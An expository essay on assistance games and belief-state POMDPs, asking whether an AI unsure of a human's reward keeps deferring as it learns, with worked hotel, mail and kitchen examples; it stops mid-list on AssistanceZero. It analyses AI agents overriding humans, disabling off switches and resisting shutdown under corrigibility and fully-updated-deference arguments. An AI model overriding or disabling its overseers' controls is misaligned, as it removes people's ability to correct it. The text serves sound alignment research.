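# Belief-state policies over an unknown reward: does the AI keep deferring to humans as its uncertainty shrinks?

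## The question and the ideas it needs

Designers usually build an AI agent to maximise a fixed reward, a number that scores how well things are going by a rule they wrote in advance. In an alternative design, the agent's goal is to get a human what she wants, but it does not know what that is. It holds a probability distribution over the possibilities and updates it on what she says and does. This uncertainty gives the agent a reason to check with her before it acts, because her answer carries information it lacks. But the uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns, so the question is whether it will keep checking once it is nearly sure what she wants.

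*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through two versions of a simple example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Alice has an AI assistant, Rob, which must decide whether to book her an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, and not booking is worth 0. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob instead proposes the hotel, and Alice says no whenever its value to her is negative, there is a 60% chance that she says yes. When she does, the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

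In the second version Rob is more confident, and the range runs from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but its advantage has dropped from 8 to 0.5, and it disappears if the interruption annoys Alice by even one unit.

### Rewards, states and beliefs

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of decisions made over time. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. A policy is a rule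 that picks an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones.

In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) part of the state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from observations. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single best guess would serve it badly, so it needs to keep track of both possibilities and the probability of each. A probability distribution like this over the hidden possibilities is called a belief. The robot can also read a sign or stop to ask the way. The model treats these as ordinary actions, which can have downsides (asking delays the robot's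 arrival). Other actions can yield information too, as when the robot drives into a dead end and learns from the crash.

For Rob, the unknown is Alice's wishes instead of the floor. The reward parameter, usually written θ, determines what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the AI has only a belief, b, about it.

Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the new observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. In the second hotel case, Rob starts out 90% sure that Alice wants the room. Suppose the answer he receives is the opposite of the truth 2% of the time, because the line is bad or Alice is not always candid. If he hears "no", the weight on "she wants it" becomes 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the weight on "she doesn't" becomes 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. The weights total 0.116,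 so the probability that she wants the room falls to 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%.

How much is an observation like that worth before it arrives? The value of information is the amount by which a decision improves, on average, if the agent looks first and chooses afterwards. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that it is never negative, provided that looking is free and that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. As Neth sets it out, with E for the possible results and f for the available actions:

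Σ p(E) · max over f of 𝔼[f | E] ≥ max over f of 𝔼[f]

On the left, the agent sees the result before picking the best action; on the right, it picks without seeing the result. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still do whatever it would have done otherwise. The two sides are equal when no possible result would change the choice. So all the value of asking Alice comes from answers that would change what Rob does, and the surer Rob is, the less he can expect those answers to add.

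However, uncertainty gives an agent a reason to ask only if a human's behaviour can settle it. An agent that cannot learn about its reward can replace the whole distribution with its average and behave exactly as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from this familiar fact about MDPs. In the first version of the example, if Rob had no phone, he would treat the hotel as worth 10 and book it.

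### What "deferring" covers

In ordinary speech, an AI defers if it asks before acting, stops when told, or leaves its off switch working. The off-switch game combines these behaviours into one move. The robot in the game can bypass the human and act at once (for example, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or shut the robot down. Most of the literature that follows from this game uses "deferring" to mean the last option. Combining the three behaviours is convenient in theory, but a real machine can show one without the others.

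An agent can ask and then not obey. After hearing "no" over the bad line, Rob gives a 16% chance to a booking worth 45 on average and an 84% chance to one worth −5, for an expected value of roughly +2.8. That beats doing nothing, so Rob, if free to choose, books the hotel anyway. According to Neth, Good's theorem covers learning, but deferring also removes the option of hearing the answer and overruling it. With a 2% error rate, a binding promise to follow Alice's answer is worth about 39.7 to Rob, compared with 40 for booking outright.

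Stopping when told does not guarantee a working switch either. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse an agent whose utility function compensates it for being shut down, by exactly enough to make it indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Press it, and the agent stops. But put the same agent in charge of a construction project, where it has to write the software that runs the heavy machinery, and it will not accept any cost, however small, to make the machinery halt at the same signal. The compensation cancels whatever the agent would have lost by the omission. (The remaining combination is an everyday one. A washing machine stops when told, never tampers with its switch and never asks anybody anything.)

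Later work tends to treat the parts of deference separately. *The shutdown problem* (2024) lists one requirement that the agent shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and another that it not try to prevent or cause the press. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the button its own reward term, worth 1 if the button works and 0 if it does not.

### Preferring, not minding, overriding

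The hotel sums compare deferring with the best alternative, and the difference has a standard symbol:

Δ = (expected value of deferring) − (the better of acting at once and switching off)

Δ is the incentive to defer. When Δ is positive, the agent strictly prefers to defer, which means only that deferring has the higher expected value. Rob's Δ was 8 in the first version and 0.5 in the second.

When Δ is zero, the agent is indifferent. If the range moves up again, to between 0 and 100, Rob is certain that Alice will say yes, so booking and asking are both worth 50. Rob then has no incentive in the model either to bypass Alice or to ask her. Indifference is a weak kind of safety because what Rob does depends on how the designer breaks ties, or on some small drawback that the model left out.

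A negative Δ means the agent does better by not deferring. If the action looks bad on average, the agent switches itself off, which is rarely a concern. If the action looks good on average, the agent overrides the human by going ahead without giving them a chance to object. Rob on the bad line is already in this position, with a Δ of about −0.3.

An AI is sometimes right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car's beliefs about what it should do are correct, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. But an agent whose confidence is misplaced can reason the same way. Neth argues that whether overriding looks sensible from outside depends on whether the agent began with a reasonable belief about what people want,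 and that a good starting belief is presumably about as hard to write down as a good reward function. Much of the appeal of leaving the reward open was that designers wouldn't have to specify one.

### Where the question comes from

The idea of an assistant that serves a goal it doesn't know began as a practical one. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) wanted a general theory of software that helps people with everyday tasks. Their assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not her goal, such as which dish she means to cook or which folder she is looking for. It infers the goal from her actions and helps where it can. All rewards are measured from her point of view.

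Concern about shutdown had a different origin. An agent with almost any fixed objective will do better by that objective if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, and it needs no survival instinct for that. Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for an agent without this problem, one that tolerates or assists outside correction. Their definition makes at least four demands:

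1. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

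The definition of corrigibility requires an agent to stop when told and to keep the switch working. It doesn't require the agent to ask before acting or to do any good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a proof that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, meaning an agent can have either without the other.

Soares and colleagues found even the shutdown part hard to engineer. If the agent's utility function rewards shutdown too little, the agent has an incentive to keep people from pressing the button, and if it rewards shutdown too much, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. They also doubted that making the agent unsure of its own utility function would help. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it just by telling it they are unhappy. The agent would investigate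 whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

A group at Berkeley nevertheless built its approach on the robot's uncertainty about the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from her behaviour.) Such games are now called assistance games. If the robot learns that Alice likes coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself. Fern and colleagues had treated the user as part of the environment, but in an assistance game she is a player with her own reasons to teach the robot. *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four researchers, applies the idea to shutdown. If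 the human reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan was bad by her standards, so a robot that is unsure what she wants has a reason not to disable the switch.

Russell later turned the approach into a general programme for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives it three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

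Critics focused on what happens after "initially". An AI that has learned all it can about θ, or expects to, has no further reason to defer, and if its conclusions are wrong, nobody can correct them. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where most of the *Corrigibility* team was based. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as an attempt to persuade Russell's centre at Berkeley that its research agenda will not work.

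The debate is still open. *The Oversight Game* (2025) sets aside uncertainty about preferences and studies when a human with limited attention should step in. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) brings that uncertainty back and adds a second kind. Its human privately knows what she wants, and its AI privately knows something about how good its own proposals are. The paper also notes that the off-switch game consists of a single decision. The robot in that game therefore cannot learn from one answer and then face the switch again.

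## Writing the unknown reward as a POMDP and reducing it to a belief MDP

An AI that learns what someone wants, acts on it and then has to decide again needs a bigger model than the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of parts:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in. Both players see the current state, s.
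- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a round of play if the true parameter is θ.
- P₀ is the prior, the probability of each combination of a starting state and a θ.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

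The parameter θ can be as simple or as rich as the task requires. For a coding assistant, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that θ could be the set of tests the finished program has to pass. In the paper's Minecraft experiments, θ is the complete design of a house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs.

Play begins with a random draw of s and θ from the prior. The human sees both, but the robot sees only s. In every round the two players choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot can't read that reward, however, because its policy takes in only past states and actions. (A robot that could watch its own score might work out θ without any help from her.)

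Both players also know the prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the human can therefore compute the robot's belief herself, since she has seen everything the robot has seen. The shared prior is a strong assumption, because real users seldom know what an assistant assumed about them at the outset.

### An assistant and some old mail

Suppose an assistant can archive a user's old mail. Archiving is worth +10 if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and switching itself off is worth 0. Θ has two members here, so a single number b, the probability that she wants the mail archived, describes the whole belief. Now and then she gives a hint, such as complaining about clutter or searching for a message from years ago. Each hint matches what she wants 80% of the time, regardless of the earlier hints.

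A hint in favour of archiving is four times as likely if she wants archiving (0.8) as if she doesn't (0.2). By Bayes' rule, each hint in favour multiplies the odds that she wants it by four, and each hint against divides them by four. If the assistant starts at even odds, three hints in favour raise the odds to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 64 to 1.

| Hints for, minus hints against | Belief b | Expected value of archiving | Chance that the next hint is in favour |
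|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | −6 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 | 8.82 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 64/65 ≈ 0.985 | 9.69 | 0.79 |

### Treating the human as part of the environment

An assistance game has two decision-makers and a POMDP has one, so the standard methods for POMDPs don't apply to it directly. The simplest remedy is to write down in advance how the human behaves. Let πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) be the probability that she takes action aᴴ in state s if her parameter is θ. She then becomes part of the robot's surroundings, like the weather, except that her behaviour carries information. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), although only θ is really hidden, and her actions are the robot's observations. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the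 resulting dynamics as a product:

P(s′, θ′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · 1[θ′ = θ] · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

From right to left, the factors describe the human acting according to her parameter, the parameter staying the same (the middle factor is 1 if θ′ equals θ and 0 otherwise), and the world responding to both players' actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020). The robot's best policy in it is a best response to that model of a human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) also reverses the roles, building a POMDP for the human in which the AI's fixed policy is part of her environment. It uses this to show that she can form accurate beliefs about the world if she knows how the AI behaves.

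*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler version called a supervision POMDP. In each round, the human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. Her orders give the robot information but don't change the world by themselves. The mail example is similar, since complaining about clutter doesn't change the mailbox.

Where does πᴴ come from? The usual choice, as Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out, is a noisily rational human:

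πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ))

Here Q is the long-run value of an action to someone with parameter θ, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. She makes fewer mistakes when the actions differ more in value. The user's hints, which are right 80% of the time, fit this formula if β times the difference in value between a right hint and a wrong one is ln 4, or about 1.39.

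Fixing the human's policy in advance leaves out her reasons to teach the robot, though. If πᴴ depends only on s and θ, it cannot represent a person who adjusts her teaching to what the robot already believes.

### Planning for both players at once

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use another method to reduce the problem to a single decision-maker while keeping the human as a player. The method comes from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), a control theory paper about teams whose members know different things. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information all members share. The coordinator gives each member a rule of the form "if your private information is this, do that" rather than a specific action, because the right action may depend on something only that member knows.

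For example, two controllers might each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each choose a bit in reply. Each has 16 possible strategies, so a brute-force search covers 256 pairs. A coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules for each value, or 32 in all.

In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and only the human knows it. The coordinator therefore picks an ordinary action for the robot and a decision rule δ: Θ → Aᴴ that assigns the human an action for each θ she might have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this gives a POMDP with a hidden state space of size |S| · |Θ|, in which the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the game. The proof shows that the coordinator can simulate any human policy by looking at the shared history and issuing the rule she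 would have followed at that point. Conversely, each player can work out what the coordinator would have chosen, because both have seen everything it has seen.

It follows (Corollary 1) that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, except that the human's policy also depends on θ itself. The robot therefore doesn't need to remember the conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the same result for an optimal human policy that depends on s and θ alone, but the corollary also includes the robot's belief, because the most useful thing to show a robot depends on what it already believes.

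Malik and colleagues illustrate both reductions with a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but she can't tell the robot which. Every round, each prepares one ingredient or nothing. If she ignores the robot and prepares something her recipe needs, she is part of the robot's environment. A coordinator could instead issue the rule "bread if you want the sandwich, tomatoes if you want the soup", and the robot would know the recipe after her first move. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation compares the two approaches on problems with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes. The jointly optimal pair always made the right dish, while a robot paired with a human who cooked as if alone failed up to half the time.

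The improvement requires more computation, because the coordinator has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| actions to choose from. With two recipes, that is 4² × 4 = 64 actions, and each extra recipe multiplies the number by four.

A more basic difficulty is that the coordinator does not exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the human half of the plan. In the mail example, a coordinator would choose whether the user's hints are truthful, reversed, always in favour or always against. One truthful hint settles the matter, and so does one reversed hint if the assistant knows to read it backwards. Both rules are optimal, but a user who follows one while her assistant assumes the other gets the opposite of what she wants. The coordinator's solution is better understood as an upper limit on what a well-matched pair could achieve. The 80% hints belong to the other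 reduction, which treats the user as a fixed and somewhat unreliable part of the environment.

### The belief as the state

With the human's behaviour written down, the robot can update its belief after each of her actions:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / P(aᴴ | s, b)

The denominator is the probability of the human's action, averaged over the possible parameters according to the robot's belief: P(aᴴ | s, b) = Σ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), where the sum runs over Θ. In a general POMDP, the update must also account for how the hidden state may have changed since the last observation. The robot can skip this step because θ is fixed and s is observed. The robot learns about θ only from the human's actions. The transition rule T does not depend on θ, so once the robot has seen her action, the next state gives no further evidence about θ.

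The belief is a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing relevant to the decision. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that, in POMDPs generally, an agent that keeps only its belief can do as well as one that keeps its entire history. In the mail example, the hints "for, against, for" leave the assistant's belief at 0.8, as does a single hint in favour. Ten hints can form 1,024 different sequences but lead to only 11 different beliefs. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) traces the idea to work by Åström in 1965.

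The robot's problem is now an MDP again. The new state is the pair (s, b), and the robot knows both halves. Her next action will be aᴴ with probability P(aᴴ | s, b), and if it is, the belief moves to the corresponding b′. The reward for an action is its average under the belief, as in the formal definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). The best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into what it earns now and what it leads to:

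V(s, b) = max over aᴿ of Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_aᴴ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · [ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(s′, b′) ]

This contains no bonus for learning. Information has value only through the last term, because a robot with a better-informed belief b′ makes better choices later.

As an example of the equation, suppose the mail assistant can archive now, switch itself off, or wait for one more hint before choosing, and waiting is free. At b = 0.5, archiving and switching off are both worth 0. If it waits, it has an even chance of getting a hint in favour, which raises b to 0.8 and makes archiving worth 6. After a hint against, it switches itself off. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, which makes it the best choice.

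This reduction makes the state space much larger. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) describes beliefs as forming a continuum. With n possible hidden values, they fill a space of n − 1 dimensions. In the mail example, this space is a line from 0 to 1. For 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, an exact solution is infeasible.

### The same action can mean different things

The update contains πᴴ, so the robot's conclusion depends on all the actions it thinks the human might have taken, as well as the one she took. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this a distinctive feature of assistance games. In the kitchen example, suppose the robot starts with even odds on sandwich and soup, and the human prepares bread. If she is cooking as though alone, she picks at random between bread and meat for a sandwich, and among all three ingredients for soup. The probability of bread is then 1/2 for a sandwich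 and 1/3 for soup, so the robot's belief in the sandwich rises only to 0.6. If she is following the coordinator's rule, preparing bread proves that she wants the sandwich.

The robot's assumptions about how the human chooses her moves affect whether she can correct it at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks, with two possible target shapes. At one stage, placing a block at the side is the only good move for shape A, but it is one of two equally good moves for shape B. The robot assumes that she builds as if alone. Even if it also assumes that she is perfectly rational, a block at the side raises its belief in A from b only to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the new belief is still below 1/2, and the robot finishes shape B. Her other move, a block on top, also leads to B. In that case, a human who wants A cannot get it, although the robot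 is updating correctly on its model. A robot that expects her to choose informative moves takes the block at the side as a clear sign of A.

### Why it matters that θ stays fixed

Evidence accumulates because the factor 1[θ′ = θ] keeps θ fixed. If there were instead a 10% chance of the user changing her mind about the mail between hints, a belief of 0.8 would fall to 0.74 before the next hint arrived. The belief could never exceed about 0.96, however many hints agreed, because old evidence would become outdated as fast as new evidence came in. With a fixed θ, this limit disappears, and the assistant can get as close to certainty as the supply of hints allows. The worry about an AI that has learned everything it can about θ depends partly on the assumption that θ is fixed.

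*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the human's preference change from round to round, but it requires the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when the sequence is not settled in advance.

Fixing θ also means that the robot can't change what the human wants, so it gains nothing by trying to make her easier to please. Real assistants can influence their users' preferences, which the model can't represent, so this result is less reassuring outside the model.

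### Beliefs don't drift, but they do sharpen

Could the robot expect to be talked round? Not if it trusts its own model. Take each possible action of hers, multiply the belief it would lead to by the probability of that action, and add up the results. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels:

Σ_aᴴ P(aᴴ | s, b) · b′(θ) = b(θ) · Σ_aᴴ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) = b(θ)

The robot's belief today equals the average of its possible beliefs tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. When the mail assistant's belief that she wants the archiving is 0.8, it gives a 68% chance to a hint that would raise that belief to 16/17 and a 32% chance to one that would lower it to 0.5, which average to 0.8. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. This equality holds whatever the robot does, so it can't choose questions that it expects to push its belief towards a convenient answer.

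This applies to the robot's own expectations, and other people may see a clear trend. The user knows whether she wants her mail archived. If she does, and the assistant starts at 0.5, she can expect its next belief to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An engineer who knows that the assistant has the wrong model of the user's hints may also be able to predict a trend, possibly towards the wrong answer.

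The robot can't predict which way its belief will move, but it can expect its uncertainty to shrink. One measure of that uncertainty is the variance, b(1 − b), which is 0.16 at a belief of 0.8. After one more hint, the variance will be either 0.25 or about 0.055, with an expected value of roughly 0.118.

### Why the optimal value is convex

A plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. Let α(θ) be what a plan would earn if the true parameter were θ. The plan's value to a robot with belief b is Σ b(θ) · α(θ), which is a straight line when plotted against b. The robot can pick the best plan for its belief, so the optimal value at each b is given by the highest line there. The optimal value is therefore convex in b, meaning that its graph can bend upwards but never downwards.

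Three plans for the mail show the shape, if the assistant can wait for one free hint:

- Archiving at once earns +10 or −10, so its line is 20b − 10.
- Switching off earns 0 everywhere.
- Waiting, and archiving only if the hint is in favour, earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average if she wants it and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 if she doesn't. Its line is 10b − 2.

Switching off is best when the belief is below 0.2, waiting is best between 0.2 and 0.8, and archiving at once is best above 0.8. As the belief increases, the optimal value is flat at first, then rises, then rises more steeply.

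Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected value, follows because value is convex in the belief and the belief has no drift. An observation can move the belief to several points whose average is the present belief, and the average value at those points is at least the value at the present belief. If value is linear across the whole range of those points, the observation is worth nothing.

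An agent that looks only one observation ahead can stop waiting for hints too early. At a belief of 0.8, archiving at once and waiting for one hint are both worth exactly 6. The assistant still sees a 20% chance that the user doesn't want it to archive, but a single hint has no value because even a hint against archiving would only lower its belief to 0.5, where archiving is no worse than switching off. Two hints together are worth 0.96, because there is a 16% chance that both would be against archiving, and the assistant would then switch itself off and avoid an expected loss of 6.

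### When nothing can be learned about θ

If the user behaves the same way whatever she wants, or has gone away, then πᴴ doesn't depend on θ. Bayes' rule then leaves the belief unchanged, so b is constant throughout the Bellman equation. The uncertainty affects the AI's choices only through the expected reward under b, R̄(s, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The problem is then an ordinary MDP with R̄ as its known reward.

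So uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make an agent cautious. An assistant that is 80% sure about the mail and can learn nothing more acts exactly like one that is certain archiving is worth 6. It would act the same way if archiving were worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −370 with probability 0.2, because that also averages 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for a robot that first watches a human and then works alone. In their example the product is office supplies, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, with a staple worth 1 − θ. The human can make two items. Suppose that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot starts out with every θ equally likely and sees her make two staples. It now considers every value from 0 to 1/3 equally likely, and since no more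 evidence is coming, it acts as though θ were 1/6. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Ninety staples are worth 75 to it on average and the mixture is worth 50, so it makes staples. (Using the average θ in place of the average reward works here because the reward is linear in θ.)

Even while the robot is still learning, its best action can depend only on average reward under its current belief. In the simplified game that Milli and colleagues analyse, each round is independent of the one before, and the human gives her orders regardless of what the robot does. The best robot updates its belief after every order and then takes the action with the highest average reward. It has no reason to wait, because its choice affects neither what it will learn nor what it will be able to do later. Uncertainty gives the mail assistant a reason to wait only if a hint is coming and archiving first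 would mean losing the chance to use it.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes an assistance game in which the agent learns nothing about the reward until a set time, when it learns the reward in full. Its belief stays constant until then, but maximizing the average reward under that belief is no longer enough. The best policy trades off the reward expected now against the agent's ability to pursue the true reward once it is known. For example, an assistant that will learn tomorrow what a user wants has a reason not to delete her mail today, even if deleting it looks slightly better on average.

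## Solving for the policy, exactly and at scale

The belief MDP has an optimal policy, but it is hard to compute exactly. One reason is the number of actions in the coordinator's version, |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|, which is 64 for the kitchen with two recipes. Value iteration, the standard exact method, works backwards from the last round and builds a list of conditional plans. Each plan has an action for the current round and a follow-up plan for every move the human might make. With 64 actions and four possible human moves (three ingredients or nothing), there are 64 plans for one round and 64 × 64⁴, or about a billion, for two. With a third recipe, there are about a trillion plans for two rounds. The method can discard any plan that is not the best at any belief, but only after generating it.

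### An exact shortcut

Most of those plans give the human a silly rule, such as preparing tomatoes when she wants a sandwich. In 2018 Malik and colleagues found a way to skip them. The human knows θ, so for any given robot plan it is possible to work out her best move. Value iteration also works backwards, so by the time it considers a plan for the robot, it has already computed what every follow-up plan is worth for every θ. The modified Bellman update uses those values to fill in her move:

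α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_σ′(s′, θ)

Here σ is the robot's plan, aᴿ is its first action, and σ′ is the follow-up that the plan prescribes after the human's move aᴴ.

Suppose two rounds remain and the counter is empty. The robot plans to prepare meat now, then tomatoes if the human has just prepared tomatoes and bread otherwise. A human who wants soup gets it only by preparing tomatoes first and adding the bread herself in the second round. One who wants a sandwich can either prepare bread or do nothing. The plan therefore produces the right dish for both recipes, and the update finds it without trying all 16 rules for the human. The update searches only over the robot's four actions, so there are 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-round plans however many recipes there are.

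In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, the human who wants a sandwich does nothing in the first round. This would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, because if she did, she would have reached for the tomatoes.

They proved that the modified update still finds an optimal policy. With two ingredients, ordinary value iteration took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory at four. The modified version took 0.07 and 0.11 seconds for two and three recipes, up to about 3,500 times faster, and solved six in 0.3 seconds. An approximate version handled a kitchen with roughly 10¹⁰ states, but still only a handful of recipes.

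The update assumes that the human can predict how the robot will respond to each of her moves. She needn't be perfectly rational, because the update works with any fixed formula that turns the values of her moves into probabilities of choosing them, including the noisily rational one. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when she chose her moves to teach the robot, even if she chose noisily. When she cooked as though alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not. A pilot study found some signs that real people do teach, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

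### A cheaper method that never pays to ask

A cruder approximation, known as QMDP, avoids planning over beliefs altogether. It solves an ordinary MDP for each θ, as if the robot knew what the human wanted. The result is Q_θ(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a and then acting perfectly for that θ. QMDP averages these values under the current belief and picks the action with the highest average:

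max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

Acting perfectly for θ requires knowing θ, so the average is correct only if the robot learns θ immediately after its next action. QMDP plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step, whatever the robot does.

The mail assistant shows what goes wrong. Suppose it has two steps. In the first it can archive, switch itself off, wait, or ask the user, who answers truthfully but minds the interruption, at a cost of 1. If it waits or asks, it then archives or switches off in the second step. No hints arrive while it waits. An assistant that knew θ would earn 10 in the second step if she wants the archiving and 0 if she doesn't, so QMDP values waiting at 10b and asking at 10b − 1. At b = 0.5 the figures are:

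| First move | Value according to QMDP | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 5 | 0 |

The assistant waits, learns nothing, and reaches the second step with the same belief and no option worth more than 0. It rates waiting exactly 1 higher than asking at every belief, so it never asks, even though asking is the best first move whenever b is between 0.1 and 0.9. With more steps and no discounting, an assistant at b = 0.5 would keep waiting until the last step, always expecting to know the answer by the next one.

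If the AI cannot wait, QMDP does ask when b is between 0.1 and 0.9, but only because asking postpones the decision. It would assign the same value to a question whose answer was random.

An assistant that never asks questions may be very uncertain about what the user wants but have a planner that assigns no value to information.

### AssistanceZero

QMDP has to solve a separate MDP for every θ, which is infeasible when θ could be any of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues developed for their Minecraft game, learns to predict the goal instead of enumerating the possibilities.

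The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the goal house, but both players can move, place blocks and break them. Both players receive +1 for a block action that brings the building closer to the goal and −1 for one that takes it further away. The goals are houses that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers held some out for testing.

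Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, without an explicit model of what will happen next. The resulting assistant was no help. Nearly every block it placed or broke early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct actions and adding an extra training signal for choosing the right blocks helped a little. But they point out that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions may give it an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

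AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the system that reached superhuman level at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. AlphaZero's search needs to know the next state and the reward, which here depend on the human's action and on θ. The network therefore has four outputs, all based on the history so far:

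- a policy, which suggests promising actions for the assistant;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
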